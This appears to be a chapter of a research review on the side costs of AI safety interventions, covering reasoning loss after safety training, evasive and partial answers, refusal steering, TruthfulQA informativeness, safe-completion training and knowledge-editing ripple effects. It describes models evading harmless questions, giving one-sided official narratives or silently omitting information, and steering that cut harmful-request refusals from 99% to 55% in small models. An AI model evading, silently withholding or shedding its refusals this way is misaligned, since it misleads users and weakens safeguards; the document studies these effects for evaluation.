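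| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the average reasoning score from 63.4% to 32.5%, below its level before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the score to 56.3% but left many more harmful answers. AIME has only 30 questions, so its scores are noisy, and SafeChain's 10-point drop there amounts to three questions.

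The results for DirectRefusal may reflect the effects of short reasoning as much as those of safety training. The model was trained for five rounds on 1,000 examples with the same brief reasoning, and may have learned to reason less on every task. Fine-tuning it on equally short answers to harmless questions would help separate the two explanations.

Some evidence suggests that the loss of accuracy can be small. Huang and colleagues report that SafeChain's developers had found that training on it could improve safety and raise some reasoning scores. Huang and colleagues didn't see such a gain, but SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1 point, or about two questions. They suggest that the drop was small because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, so its style was already familiar. But harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On a third model, LIMO32B,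 SafeChain lowered accuracy by 8 points and made harmful answers slightly more common, so losing accuracy doesn't guarantee more safety.

The length of the reasoning used in safety training doesn't by itself determine how much ability a model loses. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability. DirectRefusal's reasoning was both short and fixed, which may explain why it did badly.

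Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models before and after further training. Training for reasoning usually caused low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses of cultural knowledge, and often made models considerably better at mathematics and logic. The evidence is indirect because they studied general training rather than safety training, but their results suggest that further training doesn't inevitably cause large losses.

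Researchers disagree even in how they define the cost. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance, and reports that existing remedies reduce it but leave a slight loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) leaves open whether there is any tax. If *J* is average reasoning performance, θ₀ the model before safety training and θ the model afterwards, the tax is

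$$\text{tax}=\max\bigl(0,\;J(\theta_0)-J(\theta)\bigr)$$

Under this definition, training can have a tax of zero, and *SAVeR²* aims for this. It trains a model to reason about safety, selects moderately difficult examples, and then rewards responses that pass automatic checks. But a model with 10 newly wrong and 10 newly right answers would also have a tax of zero.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

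Many multiple-choice checks don't ask the model to write anything. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 2,000 MMLU questions through steered models once each and compared the scores for the letters A, B, C and D to assess whether the models had kept their abilities. This method takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it can't show whether a steered model would go wrong halfway through a long derivation. It also wouldn't detect the loss of reasoning depth that Adarsh and colleagues found in some steered models.

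Written answers can reveal damage that multiple-choice answers don't show. Dutta and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B and two compressed versions of it what happens to the orbit of a satellite that slows down. The original model correctly answered that a slower circular orbit has a larger radius and a longer period. Both compressed versions answered that the radius would shrink, and justified this with false physics. Their MMLU accuracy was within 1% of the original's, and GPT-4 scored their written answers only about 0.4 points lower out of 10.

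Flips were also common on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require several steps. Two forms of compression flipped 12% to 30% of the answers on GSM8K, compared with 2% to 4% on TriviaQA. The models wrote out their answers on both sets, so the difference may come from the difficulty of the problems and not just the length of the reasoning.

Written tests introduce errors of their own. If an intervention makes answers longer, more of them may be cut off at the length limit and marked wrong, so Sheng and Lu excluded those answers. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained further on code sometimes answered a history question and then added a program, which made the answer hard for software to extract.

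A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, as with the amoxicillin answer that gave a bad reason. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* examines the points in the reasoning where a model proposes an answer. It measures how often steering leads the model from a wrong proposal to the right answer, and how often from a right proposal to a wrong one. It counts only cases where another attempt at the same question ended differently, so that either outcome was possible. Steering the model towards lower confidence helped it recover from wrong proposals slightly more often. With steering in the opposite direction, the model kept right proposals about as often as with no steering, or slightly more often. The method checks only the proposed answers, so it would not detect bad reasoning that led to a right answer.

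## Evasive answers

A safety intervention can make a model's answers uninformative while leaving them harmless, fluent and free of falsehoods. These invented replies show five ways of not fully answering the question "Can someone with a penicillin allergy take amoxicillin?"

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Open refusal | "I can't give medical advice." |
| Partial answer | "Amoxicillin belongs to the penicillin family of antibiotics." |
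| General advice | "Allergies differ from person to person, so it is best to talk to a doctor." |
| Change of subject | "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928." |
| One-sided official narrative | "The manufacturer's medicines meet the highest safety standards, and patients should rely on its official guidance." |

An open refusal isn't evasive, because the user knows the answer is missing and can look elsewhere. A user could mistake any of the other four for an answer. The official narrative is probably the most misleading, since it replaces the answer with one party's view and may persuade the user that there is nothing to worry about.

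### How models turn down harmful requests

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classify refusals with ideas from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Their taxonomy has three layers:

1. **Action:** whether the response complies fully, partially or not at all. Only what the response does counts, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply.
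2. **Reason:** whether the model gives no reason or cites inability, its provider's rules or ethics.
3. **Wording:** whether the refusal is explicit or implied, and which of 11 features go with it, such as an apology, an offer of other help, or actual help with something else.

The researchers sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and had GPT-5.5 label the 3,200 responses. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%, and a safety filter blocked another 2%. In the remaining 77%, the model replied without complying. Of these replies, 90% were explicit refusals. The model cited ethics in 70% and gave no reason in 23%. In 39%, it gave some other help, such as safety information, and in 55% it offered to help with something else or change the topic.

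Two of the researchers also labelled 100 responses by hand. The judge's labels matched their final labels closely for action and reason (kappa about 0.86), but less closely for whether the model had provided other help (kappa 0.61). That last label is the closest to general advice in place of an answer, so the 39% is less certain than the other figures.

Declining was usually the right response to these prompts, so the results don't show how often models evade harmless questions. They also provide little information about partial answers, because Li and colleagues applied the second and third layers only to responses that didn't comply at all. Nobody recorded whether the partial answers told the user that something was missing. The taxonomy has no category for official narratives.

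### Why phrase matching fails

The simplest refusal detector searches for typical phrases. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) used cues such as "can't", "not allowed" and "sorry" to find refusals of harmless prompts. In the table above, only the open refusal contains such a cue. The detector can also raise false alarms. "No, you can't take amoxicillin" is a correct and direct answer, but it contains "can't".

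Lists of phrases also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while models from early 2026 did so in 0% to 4%. Counting only apologies would therefore make it look as if refusals had almost disappeared. A longer list with phrases such as "I won't" would still catch most of the refusals in their data, because most were explicit. It would do much worse on topics where models avoid the question without refusing.

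### Steering a model to answer political questions

Chinese models often give evasive answers when users ask about Chinese politics. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) tried to make Qwen models answer such questions. An earlier method had sorted the prompts for building a steering vector by whether the model's answers contained refusal phrases. This didn't work on the newer models, because some of their answers repeated the government's position, changed the subject or left out the central facts without using any of the usual phrases.

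The researchers had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judge each answer. The judge saw the question and the final answer, but not the reasoning that preceded the answer. Its rubric described 12 kinds of refusal, including feigned ignorance, extreme vagueness, moral lecturing and praise of leaders. In one of the rubric's examples, the question is what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The answer is fluent and has the right place and year, but it describes New Year celebrations, with exact numbers of lanterns, dancers and types of dumpling, and never mentions the protests or the killings. Under the rubric, a partial answer counts as a refusal only if it doesn't address the core of the question.

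The researchers combined the verdicts on five answers to each question. If *z*ₖ is +1 when answer *k* is a refusal and −1 when it isn't, and *p*ₖ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens, their score simplifies to

$$c=\frac{\sum_k p_k z_k}{\sum_k p_k}$$

A score above zero counts as a refusal. For example, two refusals with a *p* of 0.5 each and one proper answer with a *p* of 0.6 give a score of (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6)/1.6 = 0.25. But the researchers report using greedy decoding, which should produce the same answer all five times, so the score would mainly reflect how consistently the judge labels a single answer.

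The steering vector comes from contrasting refused and answered prompts in the usual way, but with less weight on directions in which the answered prompts vary a lot. The table shows the results of steering against refusal in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which is large for this kind of research.

| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of sensitive political questions | 92.4% | 23.8% |
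| Refusals of harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Engineering (MMLU-Pro) | 76.9% | 67.7% |
| Health (MMLU-Pro) | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Philosophy (MMLU-Pro) | 73.0% | 69.5% |

The average of the six ability scores fell by only 2.5 points, but the engineering score fell by 9. Political refusals may also have fallen too far. García-Ferrero and colleagues had considered a refusal rate of 30% to 40% reasonable for these questions, because some could be read as incitement. In two 4-billion-parameter models, steering reduced political refusals to about a third, but it also reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 78% in one model and from 99% to 55% in the other.

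Steering changed the content of the answers. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the unsteered model suggested talking about "something more positive", while the steered model gave a day-by-day account of the protests and the killings. That account wrongly listed the dissident Chen Ziming among the dead. He went to prison and lived until 2014. When asked what young Chinese people think of their political system, the unsteered model reported strong support and recommended official publications, while the steered model described both support and complaints and cited many surveys. The study found that the steered model refused fewer questions, but it did not measure whether the answers were accurate.

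Steering in the opposite direction raised the model's refusal rate on questions about world politics from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest increase in refusals of general prompts. When the researchers tried to reach 100%, the model refused most general prompts too. A developer who wants a model to stay out of politics could therefore make it evasive about other topics too.

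### True answers that say nothing

A truthfulness score can improve because a model says less. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. A model that always replied "No comment" would therefore get a perfect truthfulness score, so they rated informativeness separately.

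| | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model tested (GPT-3) | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |

Almost two-thirds of GPT-3's true answers were uninformative. Changing the prompt greatly changed how often the model was truthful, but not how often it was both truthful and informative. A developer who looked only at the truthfulness rate could have mistaken uninformative answers for knowledge.

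Some later steering studies rate answers for both truth and informativeness. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, tested several methods on TruthfulQA. With Activation Addition, true answers from Gemma 2 2B rose from 50.6% to 67.9%, but informative answers fell from 96.1% to 86.8%, so uninformative answers more than tripled. Some of the uninformative answers may have been muddled rather than cautious, since MMLU accuracy also fell from 52% to 35%. The researchers' own method showed that this loss of informativeness can be avoided. It raised true answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 57.0% to 86.8% while informativeness stayed at about 97%, though MMLU accuracy still fell by 7 points.

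*REAL* (2025) and *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) also rate truth and informativeness separately. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses a combined score as its main measure and truth as a secondary one. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) has the model choose between a true and a false answer, a test that can't show whether the model would avoid the question when writing freely.

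The combined score can also mislead, depending on how it is calculated. *REAL* and Skifstad et al. multiply the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones, while *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* uses the percentage of answers that are both. The two methods give the same result only if truth and informativeness are independent. For GPT-3 in the table, 58% of answers were true and 63% (21% plus 42%) were informative. Multiplying these gives about 37%, but only 21% of answers were both.

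Judges also differ in what they count as informative. In *REAL*, GPT-5 mini rated 23% of an unsteered 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers as informative. In the study by Skifstad and colleagues, a different judge rated 96% of answers from a 14-billion-parameter model in the same series as informative. The Qwen models differ, but the judges' standards probably explain much of the gap. Lin and colleagues themselves describe an informative answer in two ways, as one that reduces the uncertainty raised by the question and as one that is potentially relevant. The general advice about allergies fits only the second description, because it is relevant but leaves the user as uncertain as before.

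### Training for the most helpful safe answer

Developers can also train a model to give as much help as its safety rules allow. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned to either comply or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. It gave full technical details in response to one question about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused a differently worded request for the same information.

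OpenAI first trained the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. It then used reinforcement learning, with separate scores between 0 and 1 for helpfulness (*h*) and safety (*s*). The reward is

$$r=h\times s$$

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. Suppose a detailed answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and an overview scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety. The detailed answer gets a reward of 0.2 and the overview gets 0.6, so training favours the overview. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer with a safety score of zero gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is. The helpfulness score also counts useful alternatives and clear explanations of a refusal.

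The researchers compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and o3 with GPT-5. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
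| GPT-5 (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The experimental pair is better evidence than the comparison between o3 and GPT-5, because those two models differ in many other ways. A model judge also rated answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the experimental pair, safe completions made answers safer when the prompt's intent was unclear and left them about as safe when it was openly malicious, although unsafe answers to malicious requests for illicit help became slightly more common. When answers were unsafe, they tended to be less harmful. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or severe harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

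On malicious prompts, the experimental model's average helpfulness score rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale runs from a bare refusal (1) through general safety advice (2) and a partial answer or useful alternative (3) to a full answer (4). A rise from 1 to 2 means that the model gave general advice instead of refusing, but still didn't answer the question. General advice is the right response to a malicious request, but for a harmless question it would be worse than a full answer the model had previously given. The scale also can't separate partial answers from useful alternatives, because both score 3.

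### Partial answers and missing notices

There is a strong case for partial answers when a question has both harmless and harmful uses, because a refusal doesn't help a student or a safety engineer and a full answer may help an attacker. The human ratings suggest that people prefer partial answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses steering for a similar purpose. It keeps the model's decisions about what to refuse but shifts the replies towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

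A user may not realise that an answer is partial. Someone who asks about the risks of a medicine and gets a confident overview may assume that it covers every serious risk. GPT-5's reply about pyrotechnics avoided this problem by listing the details it wouldn't provide and pointing to professional standards. The training rewards clear explanations of refusals, but Yuan and colleagues don't report how often partial answers tell users what is missing. Their reviewers also compared two answers side by side, so they could notice gaps that an ordinary user, who sees only one answer, might miss.

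Telling users that an answer is partial makes it longer and may help an attacker find the boundary of what a model will discuss. But a model can usually name the kind of detail it is leaving out without revealing it, and an attacker who gets only an overview will notice the gap anyway. Someone who trusts the answer is most likely to miss it. The objections to Anthropic's plan to weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers without telling users suggest that users mind when a developer hides such limits. A partial answer is therefore often better than a refusal, but only if the model makes clear that it is partial.

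### Scoring whether the model answered

Safety and refusal scores don't measure whether a model answered the question. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that models often gave safe replies to harmful prompts without refusing. After they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, it tended to answer safety prompts with a single letter. A safety classifier labelled many of these meaningless replies as harmful, and the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%. The researchers recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety scores to catch such cases.

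A better test lists, before anyone sees the outputs, the items that a complete answer to each question should contain. For the amoxicillin question, these are the verdict and the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin. The evaluator also marks any items that the safety policy tells the model to withhold. A judge then gives each item one of three labels:

- **Answered:** the judge can quote the words that provide it.
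- **Openly left out:** the reply tells the user that this information is missing.
- **Silently left out:** the reply neither provides the item nor mentions that it is missing.

The open refusal in the first table omits both items. The partial answer gives one and silently omits the other, and the remaining three replies silently omit both. Separate judge calls should rate safety and fluency, so that polished style doesn't influence the labels, and an answer key should determine whether each answered item is true. In this invented result, the policy allows the model to answer all 400 items.

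| | Baseline model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies | 96% | 99% |
| Fluent replies | 98% | 98% |
| Items answered | 93% | 75% |
| Items openly left out | 4% | 5% |
| Items silently left out | 3% | 20% |

The altered model looks slightly safer than the original and no less fluent, but it silently leaves out almost seven times as many items. The evaluator should report restricted items separately, because the best response to those is to leave them out openly. The evaluator should also keep separate counts of gibberish replies and of requests that a filter passes to another model.

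Each question should appear in several wordings, since Anonto and colleagues found that models can accept one version of a harmless request and refuse a close paraphrase. The test also needs the second baseline sample and the human checks described earlier. The label "answered" needs the most checking, because a judge may mistake a relevant remark for an answer.

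## Facts altered or lost after knowledge editing and unlearning

Knowledge editing and unlearning change a model's weights, so their side effects reach every user. These side effects often damage facts that follow from the edit or are closely related to the removed material, and the usual checks can miss this damage.

### How an edit enters the weights

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is the method whose edits sometimes wrecked a model in the perplexity tests described earlier. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) divide a fact into a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (is in) and an object (Paris). To find where GPT-2 XL recalls such facts, they added noise to the subject's name until the model got the answer wrong, then restored one internal activation at a time. Restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the name,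 greatly helped the model recover the right answer.

In each of these layers, a weight matrix *W* turns one list of numbers, the key *k*, into another, the value *Wk*. ROME treats the key as representing the subject and the value as holding the information the model stores about it. An edit takes three steps.

1. Run the subject's name through the model after 50 random snippets of text and average the resulting keys. This gives *k*\*.
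2. Search for a value *v*\* that makes the model produce the new object. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that it still treats the tower as a tower.
3. Change *W* so that *k*\* now produces *v*\*, with as little disturbance as possible to other keys.

The third step has an exact solution. If *C* summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, the output for any other key *k* changes by

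$$(\hat W-W)k=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*)$$

For *k*\*, the fraction is 1, so the edit takes full effect. If we ignore *C*, a similar subject whose key has the same length as *k*\* and a cosine of 0.8 with it gets 80% of the change. Including *C* reduces this spill-over along directions that are common in ordinary text, but doesn't remove it.

An edit is even more likely to alter other facts about the same subject. The key at the end of "The Eiffel Tower" can't depend on later words, so it is the same whether the sentence continues with "is in" or "opened in". The model therefore has to use the new value for the tower's age, height and builder as well as its location.

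### Three scores and one edit that passes them all

Meng and colleagues tested edits with CounterFact, a collection of false facts. Their three main scores, which are still in use, all compare the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new objects.

- **Success:** the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one.
- **Paraphrase:** the same share for rewordings of the prompt.
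- **Neighbourhood:** the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the old object, which is still correct there, remains more probable.

On GPT-2 XL, ROME had a success score of 100%, a paraphrase score of 96.4% and a neighbourhood score of 75.4%, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also had a success score of 100%, but it lowered the neighbourhood score to 40.4%.

*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) illustrates the scores with an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The first three prompts below are based on that example. The other prompts and all the answers are invented.

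| Prompt | Answer after the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | Rome | Passes on success |
| The location of the Eiffel Tower is | Rome | Passes on paraphrase |
| The Louvre is in | Paris | Passes on neighbourhood |
| The country where the Eiffel Tower stands is | France | Contradicts the edit |
| The river nearest the Eiffel Tower is | the Seine | Contradicts the edit |
| The most famous tower in Paris is | the Eiffel Tower | Contradicts the edit |
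| The Eiffel Tower opened in the year | 1911 | Damage (it opened in 1889) |

This model gets a perfect score on all three measures, and every answer is fluent. The question about the most famous tower in Paris is especially hard for ROME because the prompt begins with the city, while the edit is attached to the tower. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that changing a fact in the reverse direction, here from city to tower, takes a second edit.

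The damage can be harder to spot in longer text. Before editing, GPT-2 XL wrote that Pierre Curie often collaborated with his wife, Marie, on radiation research. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to change his field from physics to medicine, the model named "the physician Joseph Lister" as his collaborator and credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine. The edit specified neither change, though making Curie a doctor does require some changes to the account of his career.

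Such inventions may even raise CounterFact's consistency score, which measures how closely the vocabulary of the generated text matches that of reference texts about subjects that really have the new property. A made-up medical career should therefore score well. The fluency score also didn't capture a difference that 15 volunteers noticed. They found ROME's text somewhat less fluent than text from a restrained form of fine-tuning, although the two methods had almost the same score (621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for fine-tuning).

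### Ripple effects

An edit's ripple effects are the other facts that have to change along with it. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built the RippleEdits benchmark to test them. Its six criteria cover both facts that should change and facts that should stay the same. In their main example, the edit gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

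| Criterion | What the edited model should get right |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) now include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
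| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The benchmark has 2,000 edits based on recent facts, 1,000 on random facts and 1,000 on popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions whose underlying facts the model could give correctly before the edit. Failed edits and missing knowledge therefore can't explain the failures.

Across three editing methods and four models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. In every setting, the edited models correctly answered at least 86.8% of questions that used another name for the subject. They did much worse on questions about an edit's logical consequences, especially for famous subjects, which have more facts attached to them. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these questions was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones.

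The worst specificity results are for facts about the edited subject that should have stayed the same. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 37.6% of questions about other properties of that subject. ROME's neighbourhood score on the same model was twice as high, but that score covers only *other* subjects. The shared key described above may explain much of the difference.

Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. This beat ROME by 29 points on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and its failures were easier to notice. In a sample of 200 failures from each method on that model, the responses were as follows.

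| Response | ROME | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The old answer | 20.5% | 11% |
| No answer, such as "unknown" or "a mystery" | 45% | 71% |
| A wrong answer or unrelated text | 34.5% | 18% |

A user can see that "a mystery" doesn't answer the question. More than half of the failures with ROME had no such visible sign, compared with 29% of the failures with the prompt.

RippleEdits probably misses some errors. It counts a reply as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens, so a false statement after the name does not lower the score. It also tests only facts within two steps of the edit, so it would not detect a change to the population of Poland after an edit to the capital of France.

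### Why some consequences follow and others don't

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, offer an explanation based on gradients. The gradient of a fact is the direction in which to move the weights to make the model's answer more probable. For two facts *x* and *y*, with questions *q* and answers *a*, they calculate

$$\text{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\bigr)$$

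A small step along the gradient of *x* changes the probability of *y* by an amount proportional to the cosine between their gradients. The probabilities of both facts change together when the cosine is near 1, but when it is near 0, changing one fact barely affects the other, even if they are closely linked logically. ROME doesn't take a simple gradient step, so this reasoning is only a rough guide for methods like it.

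Qin and colleagues tested ROME and a related method, MEMIT, on GPT-2 XL and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The highest correlation they found between gradient similarity and success on ripple questions was 0.85. The data points formed two clusters, which the researchers think correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits. A wide gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if gradient similarity barely predicts differences within each cluster. The researchers also note that they have not shown that gradient similarity causes the ripple effects.

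Gradient similarity helps explain some strange errors. After an edit that made the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar, so the edit raised the probability of the same answer for both. An edited model could also answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks, because that wrong answer had a higher gradient similarity to the edit than "Arabic" did. When Qin and colleagues edited a bilingual model in one language and asked about the fact in the other, the similarity was near zero and the edit mostly failed to carry over.

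*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) also found that edited models ignore negation. It edited models with either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" or "is not English", then tested each edit with both "is" and "is not". The models answered "English" in all four cases. The paper suggests that editing teaches models a shortcut from the subject to the target word that ignores the meaning of the sentence.

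Embedding similarity may also help locate damage from an edit. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, found that edits tend to disturb facts with similar embeddings, including facts with no logical connection to the edit. They report severe effects on 16.51% of unrelated facts even with the best existing method. Choosing test questions by embedding similarity didn't always reveal more damage than following links in a database of facts, so it makes sense to use both.

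### Editing the consequences as well

If editing a fact doesn't update the facts that follow from it, a developer can work out what those are and edit them too. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) automates this. It finds rules in the fact database Wikidata, such as that someone's mother is usually their father's spouse, and uses a language model to discard those that don't generally hold.

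If the developer changes Alice's father to Carol, the rule about mothers applies, so the software queries the model for Carol's spouse. If the answer is Mary, the software edits two facts into the model together, that Alice's father is Carol and that her mother is Mary. Without the second edit, the model would still name Rose as Alice's mother.

After editing with plain MEMIT, Llama 3 8B learned 99.8% of the edits but got only 18.6% of their logical consequences right. Adding ChainEdit raised the share of correct consequences to 58.7% but lowered the edit success rate to 90.0%. With an improved version of MEMIT, the success rate was 98.2% and the share of correct consequences was 61.5%. Accuracy on other facts about the subject was near 40% with or without ChainEdit.

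Dong and colleagues also found a flaw in RippleEdits. Some questions depend on a connecting fact, such as which city a university is in, and the model's knowledge of it may differ from Wikidata's. A model can then reason correctly from the edit and still be marked wrong. But when they kept only questions whose connecting facts the model knew, the improved MEMIT without ChainEdit still answered just 19.5% correctly. Accuracy was 33.1% even with the connecting fact in the prompt, so missing knowledge explains only a small part of the failure.

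ChainEdit has its own risks. The name Mary comes from the model, so if the model is wrong about Carol's marriage, the method writes that mistake into the weights as a new fact. The rule is also false for anyone with a stepmother. Some edits have more than one valid consequence. If two people become siblings, either one's father might have adopted the other, and the edit doesn't determine which.

Repeating an edit is a cruder way to strengthen it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) inserted the same fact into several layers of GPT-J and stopped at six layers, when the standard scores began to show clear failures.

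### The dispute over reported success

The ripple studies examined the effects of successful edits, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, questioned whether the edits had succeeded. They took questions that models had answered wrongly from three ordinary question-answering datasets, edited in the right answers, and asked the questions again. Six methods had an average success rate of 38.5% on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, compared with the roughly 96% that editing researchers usually reported. Individual methods ranged from 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning to 1.2% for a method called GRACE.

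Most of the gap came from the test conditions. The usual test uses teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether it can predict the next token. If the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model would have written "Wilhelm Wien", it gets the first word right and the second wrong. The evaluator then supplies "Wilhelm Conrad", and the model continues with "Röntgen". It matches two words out of three, although its own answer would have named the wrong physicist.

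The usual test also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever the model would have said next. Yang, Sun and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time for 3,000 questions. These are their results for ROME on Llama 3 8B:

| Test condition | Question alone | With task instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 98.5% | 93.0% |
| Model writes its own tokens | 96.7% | 85.1% |
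| A model judge replaces token matching | 95.4% | 78.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 47.8% | 55.6% |

Edited models scored worst when they were allowed to decide when to stop. Some repeated a name over and over, which any fluency check would detect. Others gave the right answer and then added something false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one replied "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The usual test would have cut this reply after "April 1st" and scored it as perfect.

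Some of the drop may have little to do with editing. Even an unedited model often keeps writing after it has answered if it hasn't been trained for conversation. The study doesn't separate this extra text from text that the edit caused. Giving an unedited model the same answer in its prompt and judging what it writes next would help to separate them.

Results were far worse when the researchers made 1,000 edits in a row. Every method except fine-tuning became nearly useless, with an average success rate of 9.3%, and later edits overwrote earlier ones. Across all methods, the models preserved only 21.3% of unrelated answers on average. GRACE preserved all of them, but at most 2.2% of its edits worked.

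Later work has adopted the stricter test. In *EtCon* (2025), the edited model writes until it stops by itself, and a judge compares the whole response with the correct answer. But the judge only marks the response "correct" or "incorrect", so the results don't show whether a failure was an ineffective edit or an invented detail.

Researchers disagree about whether developers should edit weights at all. Yang, Sun and colleagues still consider it a promising direction, but Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, they found that editing weights consistently damaged core abilities, and that a simple system that stores new facts as text and looks them up did better in every condition tested.

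Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to directions in which a model's activations normally hardly vary. If an edit moves the activations by *c* along a direction where their typical size is *s*, the relative change is |*c*|/*s*. A shift of 0.05 is trivial along a direction where the typical size is 10, but it is five times the normal signal where the typical size is 0.01. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest direction was about 100 million times the size of the smallest. The small directions are therefore fragile, but the researchers don't assume that they carry anything meaningful, so we can't tell from this argument alone which facts an edit will harm.

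Looking facts up can also fail, since the wrong article can mislead a model steered to trust documents. But people can easily inspect and delete a stored text, whereas a bad edit to the weights leaves no readable record.

### Edited models that write at length

Most editing tests use facts that fit in a short phrase, while real updates often come as paragraphs. According to the overview in *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026), methods tuned for short facts perform worse on these longer texts. Newer methods handle them better, and carefully configured fine-tuning is more competitive than earlier comparisons suggested.

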